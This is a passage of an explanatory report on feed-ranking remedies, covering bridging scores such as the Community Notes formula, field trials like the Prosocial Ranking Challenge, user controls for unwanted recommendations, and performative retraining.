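### Three ways to compute the score

An operator who knows each user's group can calculate the share of each group that approves of an item, then combine the shares. Suppose group 1 has 70% of all users and group 2 has the rest. Item P is approved by 90% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, while item Q is approved by 60% of each. P has the higher average approval across all users, but Q ranks higher if the operator multiplies the two groups' shares or takes the lower one, because neither calculation gives group 1 extra weight for its size.

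| Rule | P (90%, 20%) | Q (60%, 60%) | R (95%, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all users | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Product of group rates | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Lower group rate | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Midpoint of group rates | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Item R's rank depends on the rule. Multiplying the two groups' approval rates lets strong approval in one group make up for weak approval in the other, so R narrowly beats Q. Ranking by the lower rate doesn't allow this. Both rules need a signal that means approval, such as a like or a survey answer. Comments are unsuitable because people also comment on posts that make them angry.

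Community Notes, the system X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts, infers the groups instead. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system then predicts the rating that rater u gives note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ absorbs the general level of ratings.
- iᵤ absorbs the rater's leniency, her tendency to call any note helpful.
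- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line that the system infers from the ratings. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, so it absorbs approval that comes from a shared viewpoint.
- iₙ absorbs what remains. A high value means that raters with diverse viewpoints find the note helpful, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains. In the basic version, X shows the note if iₙ is at least 0.40.

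Much of the bridging comes from how X fits the formula. The fit minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each i and 0.03 times the square of each f, so explaining a rating by viewpoint adds less penalty than explaining it by helpfulness. For example, with μ and everyone's leniency set to zero, if ten people at position 1 all rate a note helpful, the best fit gives the note a position of 0.83 and a helpfulness of only 0.17, so it stays hidden. If five of the ten are at −1 instead, viewpoint can't explain their agreement, so the note gets a helpfulness of 0.99 and appears.

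Once a note has many ratings from both sides, the penalty has little effect, and iₙ approaches the midpoint of the two groups' approval rates. The midpoint favours Q over P by much less than the product does (see the table's last row). X adds further rules, including a limit on how far a note's position may be from zero.

A third method is to ask a language model how a typical member of each group would react to a post, or to have it score the text for qualities such as compassion and curiosity. This works for posts that nobody has rated yet. But the results are estimates of approval, or of something that might lead to approval, so the operator needs to check them against real people's reactions.

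### How bridging could interrupt the loop, and a shift it would miss

Suppose repeated retraining has driven the two groups further apart, so that 100% of group 1 and only 10% of group 2 now approve of item P. Its average approval has risen from 0.69 to 0.73, so a system that ranks by the average would show it more. The product of the two groups' approval rates has fallen from 0.18 to 0.10, so bridging would give P a lower score even though the growing division raised its average approval.

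Trying this in the two-topic model requires a second group of users. In the original model, a topic's space is proportional to the user's interest multiplied by itself. For bridging, multiply group 1's interest by group 2's instead, and show everyone the same feed. If the groups' leans are x and y, the feed has a lean of

s = (x + y)/(1 + xy)

Groups at 0.95 and −0.95 get an evenly split feed, so each moves halfway to balance in every round, and after six rounds both are within 0.02 of it. The rule has to stay in force, because if the operator goes back to ordinary personalised ranking at that point, both groups are more than 0.9 from balance again after 13 rounds.

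The result is different for groups that start at 0.5 and −0.2. Their feed has a lean of 0.33, which pulls both towards topic A. After seven rounds both are above 0.9, even though group 2 initially preferred topic B. The gap between the groups halves every round, but nothing keeps their average from moving. Bridging therefore counteracts shifts that divide users, but not shifts they share. If a platform has made all its users fonder of celebrity gossip, gossip will score well with every group.

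Some of the benefit in this model comes from the shared feed, which would halve the gap even if the operator ranked it by average approval. Bridging also helps keep the larger group from pulling everyone toward its topic. If 70% of users were at 0.2 and 30% at −0.2, ranking by average approval would move everyone to topic A, while ranking by the product would bring everyone to balance.

### When raters adapt to the rule

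Community Notes is itself a repeatedly retrained system, because X keeps refitting its formula to new ratings. Raters know roughly how the formula works, so their behaviour can change in response to it.

Until 28 February 2022, X used a form of majority rule in which a note needed 84% positive ratings. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, 2026) compared the eight months before the switch to bridging with the seven months after it. When they fitted the formula to each period, raters' positions split less sharply into two camps after the switch. They also built a network of who rated whose notes positively or negatively. A score that equals 1 when the network splits perfectly into two hostile camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of negative links rose from 32% to 39%, so contributors rated one another more harshly, but their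 negative ratings followed a single divide less closely.

This comparison has no control group, and the number of people rating notes doubled between the periods. The penalty pulls raters with few ratings towards the middle, so an influx of newcomers could make the pool look less divided. But a weaker change also appeared among people active in both periods, so newcomers do not fully explain it. Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors gave more negative ratings because these were an easy way to earn the right to write notes. That is doubtful because X introduced the requirement only in September 2022, the last month of the study.

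That requirement was called Rating Impact. A contributor gains standing when her rating matches a note's final status and loses standing otherwise, and a newcomer needs enough standing before she can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leads people to rate notes the way they expect the system to judge them. In the paper's model, a contributor's rating is a weighted average of her own opinion and the outcome she expects. For example, a contributor whose own opinion of a note is 0.2 and who expects an outcome of 0.8 will report 0.5 if she weights the two equally, so the system records more agreement than there is.

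The data fit this account. After the scheme began, the share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. For 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how closely each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of the smaller camp's ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. But Elon Musk's takeover of the company in October 2022, just as the researchers' "after" period began, and the system's rapid growth could also have contributed to these changes. The formula also became worse at predicting the next week's ratings, which could mean that people were rating strategically or that the pool had become more varied.

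Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting each rater by how predictable her ratings are given her own viewpoint, so that she isn't penalized for disagreeing with the outcome. On past ratings, this lowered the average prediction error by 5.7%. But contributors gave those ratings under the existing rules, so the test can't show how they would behave under the new ones.

An operator who infers groups from clicks in a feed faces a similar problem. If bridging works so well that users rarely see divisive items, the operator will have little recent data on who disagrees with whom. The penalty then pulls everyone's position towards zero, and the score becomes average approval, which favours the majority. Showing users a small random sample of unfiltered items, as an exploration policy does, would keep the groups measurable.

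### Divisions that a single axis leaves out

Community Notes places raters and notes on one axis, which corresponds roughly to left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings with a second axis. The second axis reduced the error on ratings held back from the fit by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%. The researchers interpret the second axis as trust in institutions because notes about COVID and Ukraine are furthest out on it.

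A division among users that the ranking system doesn't model matters most when one side is much larger than the other. Suppose 80% of each party trusts health agencies and 20% doesn't, and an item is approved by 90% of those who trust them and 10% of those who don't. Its approval is then 74% in both parties, so a system that ranks by approval across parties would rate it highly. But almost all of the distrustful fifth of users reject it, and by promoting such items the system could keep driving them away from everyone else.

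Among Community Notes that have at least 100 ratings and barely divide people politically, X publishes 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Most of the notes at the far end stay hidden even though they have support from both political sides. Adding the second axis to the formula wouldn't change that by itself, because these notes would still get a low iₙ. The operator would have to decide which divisions an item must bridge. Requiring approval across both axes is stricter than the present rule, and requiring it across either one is looser.

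### Contested topics sink

Ranking by approval across opposed groups, or bridging, favours uncontroversial topics, because people who disagree about immigration can still agree about a recipe. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) examined 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They found that a simple form of bridging could raise the quality of the top-ranked sites but could also push down links about controversial topics.

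Community Notes shows the same pattern. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publishes 27% of notes about scams but only about 7% of those about elections or immigration. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied 13 countries and concluded that the design itself leaves polarising posts without notes (*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*). In June 2026, a false claim about vote counts in the Los Angeles mayoral election spread widely on X. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it and none appeared.

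This effect may reinforce itself. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) compared writers whose notes fell just above and just below the threshold for publication, and found that having a note published leads people to write more. If notes on contested topics rarely appear, their writers get less encouragement and may move to easier subjects or stop. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes AI accounts that have written notes since late 2025. These accounts could make up for lost writers, but their notes must pass the same test of agreement.

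Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging may need to take topics into account. An operator could first fix each topic's share of the feed, then use the bridging score to choose among posts within each topic. An immigration post that 45% of one party and 40% of the other like would then compete with other immigration posts, not with recipes. As with a cap, the operator shouldn't reset these shares based on users' recent behaviour.

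### A six-month trial on three platforms

The evidence so far concerns notes and links, but the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which produced the previous section's result on added news, tested rankings in people's own feeds. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned its 9,386 participants to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives.

Two of the alternatives used language-model classifiers to reorder posts and comments. Uprank Bridging favoured text that showed reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect or curiosity. The variant "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also penalised features such as insults, fearmongering and moral outrage. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a conservative praising a Democrat. Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected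 both parties to value. Add News inserted news from credible outlets.

The table gives each ranker's effect relative to the control group. The polarisation index combines people's warmth towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends in it. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
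|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

The overall reduction in polarisation was small. People's ratings of the two parties, on a scale from 0 to 100, were about 40 points apart, and the rankers narrowed the gap by 1.5 points. On its own, that result just misses statistical significance. The rankers had no detectable effect on empathy with the other party, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news, though general trust in other people rose slightly.

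Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day from an average of roughly 5.5, and time on Reddit fell by 0.20 from roughly 1.8, while time on X rose from about 3 minutes. People also reported worse experiences overall, on a measure that covers meaningful connections, useful learning and harmful content. Add News reduced polarisation most but also had the worst effect on experience, so an operator who cares about users' welfare can't judge it by polarisation alone.

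Only two of the five rankers, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", significantly reduced polarisation on their own. Both p-values are about 0.01, which is borderline after allowing for five tests. "Diverse Approval", the ranker closest to ranking by approval across groups, had the smallest estimated effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 0.046 to an increase of about 0.024. The trial provides no good evidence that ranking by cross-party approval reduces hostility, but it can't rule out an effect as large as that of the best rankers.

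Diverse Approval was also an indirect test of the idea, because it used a language model's estimates of approval instead of ratings from actual Republicans and Democrats. The model scored each post from 1 to 5 for an average member of each party. A post needed at least a 3 for both parties, and the lower score determined its priority. The team didn't systematically check these scores against people's reactions, and it changed the ranker's settings five times in the first six weeks. A version based on real approval might do better or worse.

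### Removing hostility for a week

The difference between the two Uprank Bridging rankers suggests that removing hostile posts may matter more than promoting friendly ones, although it could be due to chance. An earlier experiment on X supports the idea. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, later published in *Science*), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to check political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Posts with at least four of these signs made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

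For seven days in the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved these posts far down the feeds of about half of 727 people. That half ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment with 529 people, adding such posts made participants 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change to the feeds had a significant effect on engagement.

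This experiment changed the tone of the political posts people saw, whereas the Facebook study of like-minded sources changed whose posts appeared and found no effect on attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the treatment ended and didn't test whether the effect lasted. Participants reported less anger and sadness while using the altered feed, but not in the final survey, so at least some of the response was brief.

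One week of this treatment had about as large an effect as months of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The comparison is loose because one figure measures warmth towards the opposing party and the other measures the gap between the parties. But it gives no sign that the benefits build up over time, as they should if a better feed started a self-reinforcing loop.

### Whether the trial measured an equilibrium

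The trial's dates only partly support Stray and colleagues' view that about three months was enough for its effects to stabilise. The two Uprank Bridging rankers had run for about 18 weeks when the final survey began on 10 January 2025. The other three had run for 14 weeks on X and Reddit and less than 12 on Facebook.

The published estimates also combine the final survey (3,739 respondents) with one from the week before the election (5,700 respondents). When the earlier survey began, Diverse Approval had been running for 24 days on X and eight on Facebook. An average of early and late responses can't show whether an effect has levelled off. That would require separate estimates for the two surveys, and preferably a third, later survey.

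The trial measured how users responded to an altered feed, but not the state a platform would reach by retraining on data from that feed's users. Even if users had finished adjusting, the platforms' models had not, because they were still learning mostly from people outside the trial. If those models came to select fewer friendly posts, a ranker that only reordered the posts it received, usually 50 at a time, could not bring them back. Participants could also still use the ordinary feeds on their phones.

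Creators had no reason to change either, because a few thousand readers with altered feeds make no noticeable difference to a popular account. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform adopted such rankings, since less polarised people share less divisive material and creators would write for the new ranking. That is plausible, but creators could also learn to satisfy the classifier with divisive posts. For example, they could attack the other party through a personal story, one of the six qualities that Uprank Bridging rewards.

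Ranking Challenge calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and potentially compounding. The trial can't support either claim, because the team began removing the extension in February 2025, after the last survey, and nobody measured whether polarisation returned. Some of the same researchers are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related services use and create feeds of this kind. If such feeds attract enough users, researchers could retrain the ranking on those users' reactions and see whether creators adapt.

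## Giving users control over what they are shown

User controls let the person who sees the feed decide what a better feed would look like, whereas exploration, diversity constraints and bridging leave that decision to the operator. She may be able to reject a single item, change the profile the system keeps of her, tell the ranker (the part of the system that orders the feed) what she wants, or switch to a different ranker. The effect on entrenchment depends most on what happens afterwards, because the system keeps learning from her clicks, which may contradict her choice.

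### Rejecting single items

Buttons such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" let a user reject one item. The operator decides how much weight a press gets relative to the user's past clicks, how far it extends to similar items, and how soon its effect fades.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons on 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. In the design described in Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, a browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos, and random assignment determined what the button did. It sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each of four groups, and nothing for a control group. A sixth group didn't get the button. Research assistants then compared about 44,000 pairs of rejected and later recommended videos, and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected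 video.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that the most effective kind of feedback on YouTube prevented 43% of bad recommendations and the least effective only 11%. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) found much larger effects using 139 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or the political right, and then repeated a single action 40 times. The researchers measured how many of the top ten homepage recommendations were still about that topic.

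| Feedback | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% to 45% |

The two studies measured different things, but the way the accounts were used probably also explains much of the gap between their results. The automated accounts did nothing except reject videos, whereas Mozilla's participants who rejected any videos rejected about five each and went on watching whatever they liked. Mozilla's figures are therefore the better guide for someone who occasionally presses a button during ordinary viewing.

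The buttons also work less well on the recommendations that appear beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect there, and Mozilla found a smaller effect than on the homepage. A user who has cleared a topic from her homepage may see it again when she opens a related video.

One of Mozilla's participants complained that rejected content "always comes back". But *Meager and inadequate* found no significant change in the buttons' effect between the first week and more than four weeks later. The buttons let most similar videos through from the start, which could make it seem that rejected content was coming back.

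In a more recent audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether later behaviour overwrites a rejection. They ran automated accounts on TikTok's mobile app, with five runs each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each account watched videos on its topic until that topic made up roughly 40% of the feed. The researchers then copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts, so they could treat accounts with identical histories differently.

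In a preliminary test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for account copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it, and 4.75% for copies that marked it "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no viewing history. The odds of a video being about cooking were about a ninth as high for copies that marked it as for copies that kept watching. If a button cut topic A's weight in the two-topic model by the same factor, it would turn back a user at 0.7 but not one at 0.9.

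In the main runs, some copies later went back to watching the topic for 200 videos, while others kept rejecting it. The topic counted as having returned if an account that went back to it saw significantly more of it than the copy that was still rejecting it. This happened in 5 of 15 runs for accounts that had used the button and in 11 of 15 for accounts that had only skipped videos. Later viewing can therefore undo an explicit choice, though less often than it undoes skipping.

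The other ten runs don't show that the choice was permanent. After a successful rejection, the account is shown few videos on the topic, so the topic may take more than 200 videos to return. Whether it should return depends on the user. Someone who has changed her mind about cooking will be glad of it, but someone who is trying to give up betting and watches one clip in a weak moment will not.

Results like these can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found significant changes. An operator who relies on a button should test it again after each major change to the system.

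### Resetting or editing the profile

A reset wipes the stored profile, so the system treats the user as a newcomer. Suppose a user in the two-topic model has reached a lean of 1 and resets her profile. The system shows her an evenly split feed for one round, and she moves halfway towards it, to 0.5. The reset erased the system's record of her, but she still likes topic A, and the system retrains on behaviour that reflects this. Her lean rises to 0.65, 0.78 and 0.88 over the next three rounds and passes 0.9 in the fourth.

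A longer period without personalisation only delays her return. After five evenly split rounds she would be at 0.03, but 11 rounds of ordinary retraining would take her past 0.9 again. The feed for newcomers may not be balanced. If it consists of popular items and 80% of them are about topic A, one round takes her only from 1 to 0.8, and she is above 0.9 again two rounds later.

A reset works much better when the profile is wrong and the user hasn't changed. If a user's child has used her account for a month, the profile describes somebody else, and wiping it lets the system relearn her tastes. The operator also has to decide what the reset covers. If it clears her viewing history but keeps the accounts she follows, that list can still reflect what the old system recommended.

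Topic settings can be more durable because the user specifies what the profile should contain. If the user sets her feed's lean to 0.2 when she joins, and the operator holds it there whatever she clicks, she stays at 0.2. If she had already drifted to 0.9 under ordinary ranking, restoring the original setting and keeping it in force would move her to 0.55, then 0.38, then 0.29, and on towards 0.2.

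If the operator uses the setting only as a first guess and updates it from her clicks, she follows the same path as a user who never chose a setting, and reaches 0.9 after six rounds. TikTok, for example, asks new users which topics interest them. The protection this gives them depends on whether the system still uses their answers after thousands of views.

### Which items a user can reach

A control is of little use if the user can't use it to bring the content she wants into her feed. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) defines an item as reachable for a user if some action open to her would make the system recommend it. Her recourse is the percentage of items she hasn't seen that she can reach. An item is available if at least one user can reach it.

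The answer depends on which user actions count. Dean and colleagues considered history edits, in which a user can change any of her past ratings, and reactions, in which her past ratings are fixed and she can only rate a new batch of recommendations.

They applied the idea to matrix factorisation, the kind of recommender that Kalimeris and colleagues modelled. Some items can never come first in such a system. Suppose four films have the coordinates (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a fifth has (0.4, 0.4). A user at (1, 1), who likes both qualities equally, gives the fifth film a score of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, but gives the first and third films a score of 1. Wherever she moves, one of the four outer films scores higher than the fifth. In general, if the system recommends one film at a time, the available films are those at the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the films.

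Checking every possible user would take too long when a system recommends several items at once, so Dean and colleagues proposed a shortcut. For each item, the operator imagines a user whose numbers equal the item's own and checks whether the item makes that user's list. If it does, the item is available. Some available items fail this test, so the number that pass is a minimum for the number available.

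The team ran the audit on models trained on ten million ratings of 10,681 films. When the model used 16 numbers to represent each film, the audit confirmed that only about 60% of films were available to users who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 numbers, it confirmed about 99%. The films that failed the audit tended to have fewer and lower ratings. If the system never recommends them, they will collect few new ratings, and Dean and colleagues suggest that retraining may then make the problem worse.

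Users with long histories could reach more films by editing their past ratings than users with short histories could, because they had more ratings to change. But they could reach slightly fewer by reacting to new recommendations, because their past ratings stayed fixed and limited the effect of new ones. An operator who wants long-standing users to be able to leave an entrenched state should therefore let them change old records as well as rate new items. Users could also reach slightly more films by reacting to five random films than by reacting to the five with the highest predicted ratings.

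Even complete recourse doesn't prevent entrenchment. In the two-topic model, a user with a lean of 0.9 could get a feed dominated by topic B by behaving for one round as if she preferred it. She still drifts towards 1, because she has no reason to behave that way. At a lean of exactly 1, her feed contains no topic B for her to react to, so she would need a search box or a topic setting to find it. An operator who measures reachability therefore can't tell whether users will make the changes available to them.

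### Making requests in plain language

With a language model, a user can write what she wants, such as "more local news and less about celebrities", and the system can score each candidate item against that request. She can also ask for qualities that a fixed list of topics doesn't cover, such as a calmer tone or longer explanations. The operator decides how the system interprets the request, how long it applies, and how much weight it gets when it conflicts with predicted clicks.

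The weight an operator gives a user's request largely determines the outcome. Suppose a user in the two-topic model asks for an even split, and the operator gives her request 30% of the weight and the ordinary ranking 70%. The arithmetic is the same as for 30% random exploration, so she settles at a lean of 0.63, with 82% of her interest in topic A. Her request brings her back to balance only if it gets at least half the weight.

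Retraining can then gradually weaken the request's effect on the feed, even though the request remains in the user's settings. If the system learns how much weight to give the request by maximizing clicks, it will find that a user at 0.9 clicks more when the weight is lower. To prevent this, the operator has to fix the weight outside the training process and check regularly that the feed still matches what she asked for.

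The wording of a request also matters. If the system takes "less of topic A" to mean a feed with 20% less lean than it would otherwise show, she settles at 0.77, because that baseline follows her own drift. "At most half topic A" sets a fixed limit, which brings her back to balance for as long as it applies. When a request is vague, an operator could ask the user to confirm a specific share before the system stores it.

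The Prosocial Ranking Challenge comes close to a test of this technology. Stray and colleagues used language-model classifiers to score posts in the feeds of thousands of people as they browsed, so the scoring is feasible. But the researchers wrote the criteria, so the trial can't show what users would ask for, whether they would recognise the results as what they meant, or whether their requests would still take effect after retraining.

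### When a changed user asks for more of the same

One objection to all these controls is that the system may have shaped the wishes users express through them. A user who has drifted to 0.9 may sincerely ask for a feed at 0.9. In the two-topic model she would then stay at 0.9, and the control would preserve the shift.

The usual argument for user controls is that a considered request differs from a click. Someone may watch every betting clip that appears and still want to see fewer of them. Controls can help her even if the system has influenced her wishes, as long as those wishes are more moderate than her habits. Suppose her lean moves halfway toward the feed's each round. If she always asks for and gets a feed with half her current lean, her lean falls by a quarter each round and she gradually returns to balance. But if she asks for a feed that leans further than she does, the control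 speeds up her drift.

Evidence suggests that people's wishes often differ from the system's predictions. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 US adults, and among those who knew of the "Not interested" button and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. But these users had noticed something they disliked. Someone who enjoys her recommendations because the feed changed her tastes has nothing to report, so a lack of complaints is not evidence that a system hasn't changed its users.

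An operator can look for such cases by comparing changes in users' requests with those in a holdout group, as with survey answers. The operator could also show a user the request she made when she joined and let her choose between it and her current feed. Her choice would not settle which is better for her, but she would know both options when she made it.

### Switching to a different ranker

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. It makes no predictions about her, so there is no model of her tastes to retrain. Her choice of this feed lasts as long as the platform keeps the setting.

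Around the 2020 US election, researchers moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that the change substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. Users saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

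Either the algorithms had never changed anyone's attitudes, or they had caused changes that persisted after the switch. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues distinguishes these possibilities better because it turned the algorithm on for some people and off for others, and only turning it on changed political views.

Switching the algorithm on made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. It moved people by 0.12 standard deviations on the overall index of political views. Switching it off moved them by only 0.02, in a conservative direction and well within what chance could produce. About three times as many people took part in the switching-off half of the experiment, so a reversal as large as the shift from switching it on would very probably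 have shown up.

Changes in whom people followed could plausibly explain the asymmetry, and the researchers have direct evidence for part of this explanation. They examined the chronological feed that each participant would have seen at the end of the seven weeks, regardless of which feed they had been assigned. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm had therefore changed what people would see without it. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

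The two-topic model can reproduce this pattern. Suppose a chronological feed has the same lean as the accounts a user follows, and those accounts initially match her own lean of 0.2. She stays at 0.2 until the algorithm is switched on, then drifts to 0.9. If she has since followed new accounts and her list now leans 0.9 too, switching the algorithm off leaves her at 0.9. If her list still leans 0.2, she drifts back towards 0.2. A chronological feed can therefore prevent a shift in new users but may not reverse it in existing users whose follows have changed.

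The experiment doesn't prove that follows account for the whole asymmetry, because it didn't randomly assign which accounts users followed. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could make people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently to content. An operator could test the role of follows by inviting a random half of the users who switch the algorithm off to review the accounts they followed while it was on.

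A user can also hand the ranking to a third party, through a browser extension or a network that lets outsiders build feeds. The platform's retraining can't directly overwrite that choice. But an extension that only reorders posts still depends on what the platform's system has selected. An extension can avoid this by adding posts from elsewhere, as one treatment in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did with news. A third-party ranker that retrains on clicks can also create the same loop as the ranker it replaced.

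### How many people use the controls

Many people don't know that the controls exist. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% had not heard of YouTube's "Not interested" button, and only 35% knew of "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla gave its own button to people who had volunteered for a study of unwanted recommendations, but only about a third of them ever pressed it.

The design of a control affects how often people use it. Mozilla's button needed one click, whereas YouTube's own controls needed at least two. People who had the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people who didn't. This difference was not statistically significant because a few people gave enormous amounts of feedback, but it was significant among participants who had given feedback no more than 50 times (50 against 23 per 1,000 videos). Mozilla found no sign that the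 button reduced viewing. Even at the higher rate, the system recorded more than twelve watched videos for every piece of feedback, so if an operator gives both kinds of record equal weight, viewing will far outweigh feedback.

Defaults matter too. Before the X experiment, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The participants were active users recruited by a survey company, so the shares among all users may differ.

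Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. Article 27 adds that where several options exist, users must be able to choose between them easily. Bits of Freedom's *We filed a complaint against Meta* (2025) objected that Facebook and Instagram users could not make an unprofiled feed their default. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained that YouTube's unprofiled option was hard to reach.

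Bits of Freedom, a Dutch organisation, then took Meta to court. Fabbri (2026) recounts in *Ineffective by design* that Meta's apps returned users to the profiled feed whenever they opened a new session, and sometimes when they moved between sections. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice of feed until they changed it. Meta complied in January 2026, and an appeal court upheld the order in March. By May, Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Until Meta complied, users who wanted to stay off the profiled feed had to choose again each time, regardless of what the model had learned about them.

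Little is known about how many people use the unprofiled option. In August 2025 the European Commission was still inviting bids for research into how often users switch to it or change other recommendation settings. The Dutch ruling could provide some evidence, because Meta kept about 4% of users on the old interface until at least mid-March 2026, citing technical problems. If Meta picked them at random, comparing them with the rest would show how much a lasting choice increases uptake.

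## Training for results after users respond

The remedies so far mostly change what a feed contains or who decides it. An operator can also change the goal of training and aim for the performatively optimal model, the one that will score best once users have responded to it.

### The term that retraining leaves out

In the first section's worst-case example, the data follow the model, with z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Retraining leads to θ = 0, the worst model in the range. Suppose the operator treats the data as fixed when he works out how the loss changes with θ. He gets a rate of θ − z, which equals 0.25θ. This is positive whenever θ is positive, so he lowers θ, and repeating the step brings him down to 0.

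But the data move too. Each unit of θ moves z by 0.75, and each unit of z changes the loss by −θ, so the response of the data adds −0.75θ. The full rate is

0.25θ − 0.75θ = −0.5θ

which is the slope of the performative risk, −0.25θ². Its sign is the opposite of what the operator saw in his data, so he should raise a positive θ, not lower it.

If he starts at 0.8 and moves against the slope by its full size each time, then without the response term his steps are the same as those of ordinary retraining. With the term, his first step would take him to 1.2, so he stops at 1, the edge of the range, where the risk is lowest. The correction also works after ordinary retraining has brought the parameter close to 0. Twelve rounds of ordinary retraining lower it to 0.025, and ten corrected steps take it from there to the edge. At exactly 0 both terms are zero, so he would have to nudge the parameter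 first. He can't then go back to the old objective, because at θ = 1 the data are at 0.75, so ordinary retraining would pick 0.75 next and the parameter would start falling again.

The operator can compute the ordinary slope from the existing log, but not the response term, which depends on what users would do under a slightly different model. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain the response term.

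### Three ways to get the response

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, estimate the response from the models that the operator has already deployed. They call their method performative gradient descent:

1. Deploy several models in a row, updating each by ordinary gradient descent.
2. For each model, reduce the users' data to a few summary numbers, such as an average.
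3. Compare the changes in these numbers with the changes in the parameters, to estimate how strongly users respond.
4. Compute the response term from this estimate, add it to the ordinary slope, move the parameters a step downhill, deploy the new model and repeat from step 2.

In the example, models at 0.8 and 0.6 produce data at 0.6 and 0.45. The data moved by 0.15 and the parameter by 0.2, so the estimated response is 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, which is correct. With real data, a step that is too short magnifies errors in the averages. If each average can be off by 0.01, the estimated response can be off by 0.1 when the two models are 0.2 apart, and by 2 when they are 0.01 apart. A step that is too long causes a different error, because the response may change between the two models.

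The operator has to know the general shape of the data's distribution in advance, such as a bell curve whose centre moves with the model, and needs at least as many past models as the model has parameters.

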